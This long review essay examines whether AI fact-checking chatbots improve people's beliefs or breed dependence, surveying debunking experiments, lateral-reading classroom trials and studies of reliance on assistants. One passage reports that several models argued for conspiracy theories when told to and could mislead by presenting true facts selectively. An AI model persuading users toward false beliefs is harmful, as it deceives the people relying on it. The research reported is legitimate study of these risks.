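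Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness. He can raise objections, but he has to let the doctors decide whether they are good.

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer compares three ways to respond to a disputed public question: adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment, or study the arguments and decide for oneself. He thinks deciding for oneself is usually irresponsible, because the experts know more and have thought about the question for longer. Neil Levy adds in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022) that laypeople who investigate expert topics may talk themselves out of a correct view. He still values such research as a way to understand a subject, as long as people don't expect to overturn the experts' conclusions.

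The philosopher Thomas Grundmann takes the even stricter position that once people learn what an authority believes, they should set aside their own reasoning on the question. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), which quotes him, objects that this way of describing experts and laypeople is too compatible with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence.

These arguments count against asking beginners to weigh scientific evidence, as Caulfield's chocolate exercise does, but they hardly apply to lateral reading, which is mostly a way of deciding whom to trust.

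### Better readers or better sources

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, imagines a man called Ted who believes whatever his online sources tell him and knows nothing about how reliable they are. If they are unreliable, Ted could learn to judge them better, or someone could give him better sources. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that improving the sources is at least as easy as improving Ted's judgment. People barely beat chance at telling whether someone is lying, and judging whether a source is competent often takes knowledge that Ted lacks. Schools already do something similar when they vet teachers and textbooks so that pupils can trust them.

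Ahlstrom-Vij defends Ted against the charge that he should have checked his sources, arguing that he would gain nothing by it if they were in fact reliable. If he checked them well, he would keep using them and have wasted some time, and if he checked them badly, he might drop them for something worse. Ted does depend on his sources, but everyone who relies on scientists is dependent too, and Ahlstrom-Vij sees nothing unhealthy in that unless the scientists are misleading people.

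The argument is neat, but it depends heavily on the assumption that Ted's sources are reliable and would still be reliable if things had gone slightly differently, including any he might have used instead. Someone who relies on an assistant meets that condition only if the next version and the one that comes free with her phone are just as good. Ahlstrom-Vij would reply that training people to cope with all these situations is no easier than ensuring that their sources are reliable. He may be right, but when those sources fail, people need some skill at choosing others.

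Hardwig acknowledges that the choice is difficult. A layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. She can ask other experts to rank the candidates, but then she is relying on those experts. If she cannot find out who the experts are, she cannot rationally defer to anyone. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgment where she can.

Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Lateral reading is a good way to confirm them, so someone who followed Hardwig's advice would still need to know how to do it.

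An assistant can take over much of this work, but the user must also choose which assistant to use. When an assistant checks a health tip or a news story, it usually passes on what other people have found, and Hardwig insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The user is therefore trusting the assistant to pick the experts. That is reasonable if she has good reason to think it picks them well, which depends on how accurate assistants are.

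### Eight minutes with a conspiracy believer

The best evidence that a machine can correct people's beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that believers hold on to these theories because they satisfy a need for certainty or control, so facts would make little difference. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested another explanation, that believers had never heard good enough counterevidence that addressed their own reasons.

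Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated how likely the sentence was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who gave at least 50. Some of them, chosen at random, then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which took about eight minutes. The researchers had given the model these participants' reasons and instructed it to change their minds. The rest talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

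In the first experiment, with 774 believers, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated one. About 27 per cent of the people who had the debunking conversation ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation.

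A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But the researchers had told the model which side to argue, whereas an assistant asked about a headline has to work out whether it is false. About 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The conversation did not significantly lower their belief, which is reassuring, but there were far too few of them for a firm conclusion. Participants were also paid, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to discuss their theory with a chatbot.

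### Evidence does most of the work

The conversations combined facts, politeness, length and the novelty of talking to a machine. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which ones mattered by changing one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers. The table shows the average fall in belief for the main versions.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
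|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model has to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. The experiment could detect only large differences, of roughly half the standard effect or more, so the other features may also contribute. The version without evidence also lacked several things at once, including specific facts, citations and logical argument. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

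Awe of AI doesn't seem to explain the results either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas by about 5, whichever label people saw. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later described it in terms that showed they took it for a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI.

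Boissin told PsyPost (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*) that this did not mean the source never matters. In a later experiment, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*) had people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew it was an AI, and by almost twice as much when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which makes the two groups less comparable. Even so, belief fell in both groups, and the AI label did not increase the effect.

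All this supports the third view, though imperfectly. The experiments show that a machine can leave people with truer beliefs, but the participants did not defer in the way that Hardwig and Grundmann recommend. They changed their minds in response to arguments they read, but took the facts in those arguments largely on trust, since the experimenters never asked them to look anything up.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

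Conspiracy theories tied to prejudice might be harder to dispel. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a January 2025 experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the paper. Some participants discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Others discussed working from home, and a third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

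The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated one and by 9.3 points more than the label, so the label lowered belief by only about 4 points more than the unrelated conversation. The label resembles a verdict without reasons, and people mostly did not defer to it. But they had not asked for it, and it came with an accusation, so their response is a poor guide to how people treat a verdict they requested from an assistant they trust.

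About five weeks later, 896 participants returned. Among those who had discussed their theory, average belief had fallen from 82 to 67 and then risen to 70. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect survived. This is less than the averages suggest because belief had also fallen among people who had not had the conversation.

The conversation did not change how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated conversation. It is less clear that this effect lasted, because a simple comparison of the groups at the follow-up found no significant difference in attitudes.

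### Who controls the checker

Widespread deference can make a group less reliable even as it makes each member more accurate. Suppose a thousand people judge a claim independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Many will be wrong, but the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all ask the same assistant instead, and it is right 95 per cent of the time, each person does better on average, but when the assistant is wrong, they are all wrong and nobody is left to notice the error.

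Real people are much less independent than those in the example because they read the same posts and make the same mistakes, so the loss is smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij also accepts that somebody has to inquire. But a minority who still check claims for themselves protect everyone else, which is a reason to preserve the skill even if most people could manage without it.

Deference also gives power to whoever runs the checker. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points and arguments for it raised belief by 11.9. Participants rated the model as equally unbiased whichever side it argued, and they rated the arguments for the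 theory as stronger.

A conversation correcting the false claims undid the rise in belief. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points and debunking worked about as well as before. The model could still mislead people a little by presenting true facts selectively. Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it or refused. Developers can evidently build a checker that resists such instructions, but users are unlikely to be able to tell from a conversation whether theirs does.

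*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, and that this perception also lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally. Such wariness protects people only if the model is actually biased. If they wrongly believed an honest checker was biased, it would lose users it could help.

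### The next claim

The debunking experiments measured lasting corrections to participants' beliefs, but they didn't test whether participants could check unfamiliar claims on their own.

The effect may spread to other beliefs. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues also asked about 15 common conspiracy theories. After the debunking conversation, average belief in the theories it hadn't covered fell by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points lower two months later. However, these theories already existed, and many participants had presumably made up their minds about them.

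The closest test of carry-over to something new is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran debunking conversations within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, participants' belief in their own theory about the event fell about 7 points more than after an unrelated conversation. They then waited for another event that would attract conspiracy theories.

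After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, 270 of the original believers answered a new survey. Among those who had been through the debunking conversation, the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people were about half those of the others. The test after Kirk's death was larger, with 872 people and a preregistered analysis. The earlier conversation made almost no difference to what people believed about the event in that test, an attack on a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among people who had been through the conversation, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

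The null result deserves more weight because it came from a larger, preregistered study. The second assassination attempt on Trump was also so similar to the first that people could have reused much of what the model had told them. Even a clear carry-over would be ambiguous, because the surveys measured how strongly people believed in conspiracies. Someone who had learned to investigate claims could give the same answers as someone who had merely become more doubtful of conspiracy theories. To tell them apart, researchers would need to retest people without AI help on a mix of true and false claims and record how they checked them.

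## Whether checking can be taught without AI, and whether it lasts

Education researchers were running similar tests before chatbots became common. They taught students to check online sources, gave them new material to judge and compared them with students who had not had the lessons. Their results give a benchmark for assistants. If good teachers can't build the skill either, an assistant's failure to build it is little evidence of a problem specific to assistants, but that failure would need explaining if a few hours of teaching can work, since people use assistants every day.

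### Six lessons in Lincoln, Nebraska

A district-wide trial in the spring of 2019 tested the fact-checkers' methods in ordinary schools. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 high school students who had six lessons on judging online sources with 228 who took their usual government course. The students' own teachers gave the lessons after some training, for a total of five or six hours over three months. The district was Lincoln, according to the Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*.

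In the plan for the third lesson, the teacher first demonstrates vertical reading on the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies mosquito nets. The site has a .com address, a plain design and red tabs asking for money, which might put off a vertical reader. The students then search for the charity in groups and find that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective. The next example is a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows that he sells controversial supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him about illegal claims for his products. The charity is more trustworthy than it looks and Mercola is less so, so students who had only learned to doubt everything would misjudge the charity.

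Wineburg and colleagues had tried out an earlier version of the lessons on 441 students on the West Coast. They learned mainly to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and they gave more of the time to lateral reading.

Students took a test before and after the lessons, with the same questions but different material. In one task, they judged whether a climate change website funded by fossil fuel companies was reliable. In another, they chose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a weaker page with a university web address.

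*A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020) reported on an early version of the study. Students who had the lessons gained about two and a half points on a 14-point scale, compared with just over half a point for the others. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), Stanford's summary of the published version, reported that the students did twice as well as before but still earned only half the possible points. The two accounts don't match exactly, since a student who doubled her score by gaining two and a half points would have five out of 14, which is less than half. Both describe a clear improvement from low scores to middling ones.

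The researchers randomly assigned whole schools to one group or the other. With only six schools, one unusually good or bad school could have noticeably affected the result. The researchers also wrote the lessons and the test. Sawchuk mentions preliminary signs that Black students and students who did not speak English at home improved less than their classmates.

Scores before and after a course show little about how students think during it. McGrew, who helped run the Lincoln study, has since addressed that question in *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), a classroom study of how students reason about sources and claims during lateral reading lessons.

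### Two college courses

Breakstone, Smith and colleagues tested whether students could learn the method without a teacher in the room (*College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, 2021). In the summer of 2020, they added four modules of about an hour each to an online nutrition course. Students watched videos, evaluated sources themselves and then watched a recording of a researcher evaluating the same sources, which is the kind of demonstration that cognitive apprenticeship relies on.

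Before the modules, three of the 87 students left a website about climate change to see what others said about it. Afterwards, 67 did. The average test score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The modules were about nutrition and the test was about social and political issues, so the students had applied the method to a new subject.

However, only 36 of the 67 students who left the page to search raised the right doubts about the website. The other 31 decided it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. The study also had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from taking a similar test twice, though that is very unlikely to explain most of the rise from three students to 67.

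*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) had a control group. Four instructors at a large public university each taught a first-year civics course both with and without lessons on checking. In total, 136 students received the lessons and 94 did not. Mike Caulfield was one of the researchers, and the lessons covered four "moves" that closely resemble SIFT. The lessons took six class sessions and included three homework assignments.

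Students took the test about two weeks after the last lessons. One of its four problems showed a photograph of flowers supposedly deformed by radiation from the Fukushima nuclear plant. To get full marks on a problem, students had to look for information outside the page and reach the right conclusion about it. Depending on the problem, between 14 and 44 per cent of the students who had taken the lessons got full marks, compared with about 1 per cent or fewer of the others. The hardest problem asked them to judge material from an organisation with a stake in the subject, such as a video about coal by the National Mining Association. After all the lessons, 39 per cent of the students still didn't get full marks on any problem.

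The two college studies had fairly similar results on this stricter measure. In the nutrition course, 36 of 87 students (41 per cent) both left the climate website and judged it correctly. A reasonable benchmark for an assistant is therefore several hours of decent teaching, which takes students from almost never checking a source properly to doing so somewhat less than half the time.

Brodsky and colleagues also asked students how often they used such strategies for schoolwork. Before the lessons, the average answer was between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7 per cent of the students got full marks on even one problem. After the lessons, students who got full marks on at least one problem did not report checking more often than the rest. Surveys that ask people how often they check things are evidently a poor guide to what they do. Knowing how the media work was not enough either. Students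 correctly answered 74 per cent of the questions on that subject before the lessons, but their scores did not predict who would get full marks on the problems.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources, including older methods from history lessons. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Lateral reading had the largest effects, though part of its advantage may come from tests that give credit for the procedure students have just practised. Teaching also worked better when it used the open internet.

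The effects also vary widely around the average. Fendt and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study of this kind could plausibly lie between −0.33 and 1.17, so a school that adopts such a course could see a large improvement or none.

### Six weeks later

Most of these tests came soon after the lessons. The best evidence on whether lateral reading lasts comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian programme for middle and high schools. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,278 students who took it. Before the lessons, students liked the idea of some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. They read laterally 11 per cent of the time before the lessons and 59 per cent afterwards, according to CTRL-F's *The Evidence*.

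A second test followed an average of six weeks after the course. The programme's press release, *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation*, reports that students' use of lateral reading had not declined at all. This is encouraging, and outside evaluators at the City University of New York led the research. But only 994 students, fewer than half, took the later test, and the teachers who found time for it may also have taught the best lessons. Six weeks is also a short time to test a skill that people will need for years.

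In a middle school study that the Digital Inquiry Group describes in *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers*, students who had learned to open a new tab and search for a website did so more often, but they also kept using the weaker strategies they already had. If those strategies take less effort, students might drift back to them after the course. Refresher lessons could help prevent this, but none of these trials compared students who had refreshers with students who had none, so we don't know how often people would need them.

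### From a list of tips to a four-month course

Schools can find five hours for a subject more easily than the general public can, so researchers have also tried much shorter lessons. In the United States and India, Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a list of six tips for spotting false stories, which takes a few minutes to read. Badrinathan (2021) gave people in India an hour of face-to-face training in two tools for verifying information. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. The tips raised discernment in India by 0.11 standard deviations, but only among urban, English-speaking internet users. They had no effect when people delivered them face to face, and the hour of training had no effect either. In richer countries, brief lessons have generally produced modest gains.

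Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues then ran a more ambitious study in Bihar, India's poorest state. They enrolled about 13,600 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages and randomly chose which villages would get a course on misinformation. Students in the other villages took classes in conversational English, so that both groups spent similar time with a teacher. The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. A state government agency officially offered it and gave certificates to those who finished.

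Students in this course learned how bias affects what people believe, which authorities to consult on which subjects, and what to consider before passing something on. In one exercise, a student playing a child had to respond tactfully to a parent who had repeated a false story at dinner. Lateral reading was not the main subject. It would have been little use to most of the students, because only 19 per cent of them used the internet.

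In the weeks after the last session, students rated the accuracy of eight claims about health and safety. Four were true (for example, that smoking causes lung cancer) and four were false (for example, that exorcism can treat snake bites). Only two of the eight had come up in class. The course raised discernment by 0.32 standard deviations, even counting students who missed some or all of the sessions. Amar and colleagues estimate that the programme as a whole moved the median student from the 50th percentile to the 61st.

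About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students. The gain in discernment on health claims was still 0.26 standard deviations. The students also did 0.31 standard deviations better on political stories from India's 2024 election, which the course had not covered. A parent or guardian of each student also took part, and those whose children had taken the course were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health claims. They may have learned some of the lessons from their children's homework and handouts.

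The effect on how well students judged sources shrank from 0.21 in the first survey to 0.10 in the second. This is a reason for caution about whether source checking lasts, although the second survey was smaller and took place by phone.

The course seems to have taught students to tell true claims from false ones, at least by the second survey, rather than only making them more doubtful. All the improvement in their judgment came from believing false claims less. Just after the course, they also believed true claims slightly less than the control group did. In the second survey, four months later, that difference was no longer statistically significant, and the two groups believed the true political stories almost equally.

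Amar and colleagues describe their study as the first randomized trial of a sustained classroom course against misinformation. They overlook the Lincoln study, which was much smaller but also assigned schools at random and spread its lessons over months.

### What made the difference

Bihar may have succeeded because it lasted six hours rather than one, and attendance records offer some support for this. Students showed no effect unless they had come to at least two sessions, and most outcomes took three. But students chose whether to keep coming, and the ones who did were probably keener to begin with. The same problem affects Brodsky and colleagues' 2021 finding that students who attempted more homework did better on the test.

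The Bihar course differed from the earlier Indian efforts in much more than length. Each session reviewed material from earlier sessions, students practised together, and the government's name gave the course authority. The researchers recruited their own teachers, including journalists and fact-checkers, because absenteeism in the state's schools is high. They hired the English teachers separately, so better teaching may explain some of the result. They doubt that ordinary public schools in similar places would do as well without such support.

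Singling out any one of these features would oversimplify the evidence, and the researchers don't do so. Chana Schoenberger reports in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that the researchers plan a further study in Brazilian schools to compare two ways of teaching the subject. Fendt and colleagues conclude only that repeated practice "may" make lessons more effective.

A single short session tends to achieve little, as one trial shows. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues briefed some of their 749 American participants on the persuasive tricks common in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. These participants practised spotting the tricks in three claims and read a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Everyone then rated 20 claims on a seven-point scale.

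On average, the briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. For claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap grew by 0.42 points. The briefing did not reduce belief in true claims. A short lesson may therefore help a little with the topics people know least about. Participants rated the claims straight after the briefing, so the trial did not test whether this small benefit lasts, even for a week.

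### When searching makes things worse

Many campaigns give people even shorter advice, which is to search online if a story looks doubtful. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021. They took popular articles from both mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Members of the public then judged whether the articles were true, with or without encouragement to search first.

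In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of ratings that were "true".

| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
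| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. As 1, with a record of people's searches | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so it affected discernment less than it affected belief in false ones. In the first and last experiments, belief in true articles rose somewhat more than belief in false ones. It rose less in the other three, where people had judged the articles before searching. The most worrying result came from the second experiment, where 17.6 per cent of people who had correctly called a false article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed a false article made the opposite change.

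Aslett and colleagues think the most likely cause is a data void, a subject on which search engines find little reliable material. Mainstream outlets often ignore a false story, and fact-checkers may not get to it for weeks, if ever. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy it from one another. Someone who searches for the story finds several pages that agree and takes them as corroboration, even though they aren't independent.

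The wording of a search strongly affects whether it returns unreliable sites. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates, a phrase reliable outlets are unlikely to use. In the fifth experiment, 63 per cent of searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered".

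When people searched by pasting in a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable site among the top ten results, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. The original article accounts for some of this, but the figures are still 57 and 18 per cent without it. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search in this way. Caulfield's routine for assistants also begins with pasting in the claim, so a good assistant has to choose better search terms than the text its user pasted in.

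In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's search results. People whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites became more likely to believe false articles, while those who saw only very reliable news sites were no more likely to believe them than people who had not searched. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who choose poor search terms may differ in other ways. It is also a little discouraging that even good results didn't make people less likely to believe a false article.

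The findings have other limits. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with firmer agreement, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the first four experiments. Search engines have also changed since 2021. Searching does not always backfire, either. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after looking for information online, though they were already fairly sceptical of them.

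These results are consistent with the classroom trials, because being told to search is very different from learning how. The Lincoln students practised click restraint and learned that a top search result can be unreliable. Participants in the search experiments had no such training, and many probably behaved like the 31 nutrition students who left the page and still misjudged it.

### What the researchers saw

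The trials also differ in how closely they observed people checking.

| Study | What the researchers used as evidence | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues | Students' answers about sources | End of the course |
| Breakstone and colleagues | Written answers that mention leaving the page | End of the course |
| Brodsky and colleagues (2021) | Trust ratings and written explanations | About two weeks |
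| Brodsky and colleagues (2023) | Students' use of lateral reading on test questions | About six weeks |
| Amar and colleagues | Ratings of claims and sources | About four months |
| Guo and colleagues | Ratings, with written explanations | Same session |
| Aslett and colleagues | Ratings, plus recorded searches in one experiment | Same session |

Written answers are better evidence than ratings because they give some idea of how a student reached a conclusion. But a search counts only if the student mentions it, so a student who checked quickly and wrote one line would get too little credit. A student who had learned the course's vocabulary might get too much. Ratings can cover far more people, as in Bihar, but a correct rating could come from a careful check, a lucky guess or something the student already knew. This weakness applies to the longest follow-up, which relies on ratings.

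Like the study of fact-checkers, these trials asked participants to check claims, so none of them directly measured whether people check habitually. The nutrition course's instructions even reminded students that they could open a new tab. In Bihar, students who had taken the course reported checking facts more often in the past two months, but the civics students' answers show that such self-reports can be unreliable. The researchers also entered the Bihar students in a lottery and let them choose between subscriptions to a serious newspaper and an entertainment magazine. The course did not make them significantly more likely to choose the newspaper.

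Aslett and colleagues came closest to studying people who check of their own accord. Some people in their control groups looked articles up without being encouraged to, and they were more likely than those who did not search to believe the false ones. The searches may have misled them, or people may look up a story mainly when they already half believe it.

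## What users can do after an assistant has given them verdicts

Several hours of good teaching can make students noticeably better at checking sources. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people also learn from a chatbot that checks claims for them. In both, participants had the chatbot's help with some claims and later judged new ones without it. The help made them much more accurate, but the improvement did not carry over to the new claims. It is much less clear whether the help also did harm, although news coverage of one experiment reported that it did.

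### A month with a persuasive chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 adults in the United States and Britain for four weeks. The researchers had recruited 105, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. In each of weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and judged four new items on their own.

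The fake items were AI-generated pictures and captions, such as a scene of violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and could search Google. Rani and colleagues adapted its instructions from Costello and colleagues' conversations with conspiracy believers, so it was designed to persuade people of the right answer. They first ran it on 55 items and threw out the six it got wrong, so participants practised only on items the assistant had already judged correctly.

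In one conversation, a participant thought that a real photograph of people voting in a village in Kyrgyzstan was probably fake. The chatbot said that the *New York Times* and others had covered the vote. The participant objected that the soldiers in the picture made it look staged, and the chatbot replied that troops often guard polling stations in unstable countries. The participant then asked whether the men might be a militia, what the building was and whether the country was a democracy, and the chatbot gave a reassuring answer each time. By the end, the participant was 100 per cent sure that the picture was real.

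That was the right conclusion, but the chatbot had done the searching. Its instructions stated that the user could not look anything up or read its sources. The participant learned something about Kyrgyzstan, but very little about how to check another photograph.

The conversations persuaded participants effectively, raising their accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99 per cent.

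The study measured unaided accuracy at the start and end of each session. The judgments at the start are the closest it came to an unaided retest, because about two weeks had passed since the last conversation. Accuracy on these was 3.4 points higher in week 2 than in week 0, and 6.8 points lower in week 4, but chance could explain either difference. The judgments at the end came minutes after the conversations. Accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a drop that would rarely occur by chance. Nearly all of the drop came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

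MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* mistakenly reported that unaided accuracy had fallen by 15 points "compared to before the study started". Accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the tests participants took just after talking with the chatbot in week 0 and those they took just after talking with it in week 4. The comparison MIT News describes showed a fall of 6.8 points, which may be due to chance.

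The choice of starting point matters because the first conversations may have briefly improved people's accuracy. If so, part of the later decline would be that improvement fading, and participants could have ended the month no worse than they began. Comparing accuracy before and after each week's conversations would help settle this. Rani and colleagues name that comparison as one of their two main tests, but their written results report the change between weeks instead. The research group's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, is more careful than the news story and describes a decline in performance "immediately after using AI".

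### Other explanations for the decline

Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or fatigue caused at least part of the decline at the end of sessions. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and participants reached the final items after four conversations. Tiredness can't fully explain a difference between weeks, since participants were presumably tired at the end of the first session too. But they may have grown more bored as they repeated the routine for a third time. The later sessions also ended with six items instead of four, because the researchers added two that participants had seen before.

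Harder items are at least as good an explanation for the week 4 drop. Each session needed new items, and the pool had only 49. The paper's description suggests that each session used a different part of the pool, and it does not report any check that the parts were equally difficult. The items came from a dataset that Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) describe in *MiRAGeNews*. In their test, 112 students in a graduate course on language processing spotted 60.3 per cent of the generated images and 53.5 per cent of the generated captions, not much better than guessing. On such a difficult test, a few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could noticeably lower the average. This would also fit the finding that accuracy fell on fake items but not on real ones.

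In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for how to run such studies, Trattner (2026) warns that a difference in scores between two sets of items does not measure a loss of skill if the items' difficulty is unknown. He recommends rotating matched lists, so that some people start with the items that others see at the end.

The most serious gap is that no group did the same tasks for a month without the chatbot. If such a group had declined as much, the chatbot would not be to blame. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point to a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. In that study, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced in their clinics and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But Trattner notes that this study has much the same weakness, because other things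 may have changed in the clinics over the same period.

The contrast between the two unaided measures is also weaker than the paper implies. Rani and colleagues treat the steeper fall at the end of sessions as a sign that recent use of the chatbot affected people. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives that difference a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Accuracy may have fallen equally on both measures, in which case recent use would have had no effect.

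Even so, a short-lived dip after losing an assistant is plausible, because it has appeared in experiments with a comparison group. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the answers, and they removed the sidebar without warning for the last three problems. The other participants worked alone throughout.

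In the largest experiment, people who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final fraction problems, compared with 77 per cent of those who had not. In a reading comprehension test, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and the AI users also skipped more questions (8 per cent compared with 1 per cent). The losses in the fractions experiment were mostly among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, but they had chosen to work that way and may have been keener to learn.

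Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Their result makes it more likely that some of the dip at the end of the sessions in the month-long study was real. But it doesn't explain why the dip would have grown from one session to the next, and it concerns fractions and exam passages, not news.

### Which conversations seemed to help

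The month-long study also found that people's accuracy on fake items correlated with how the chatbot talked to them. Rani and colleagues used a language model to label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions, giving away the answer or suggesting that the user check other outlets. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversations (a correlation of −0.18) but higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). Asking people how confident they were was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42). The researchers told MIT News that an AI can act "as a coach, versus as a crutch", depending on how it interacts with people.

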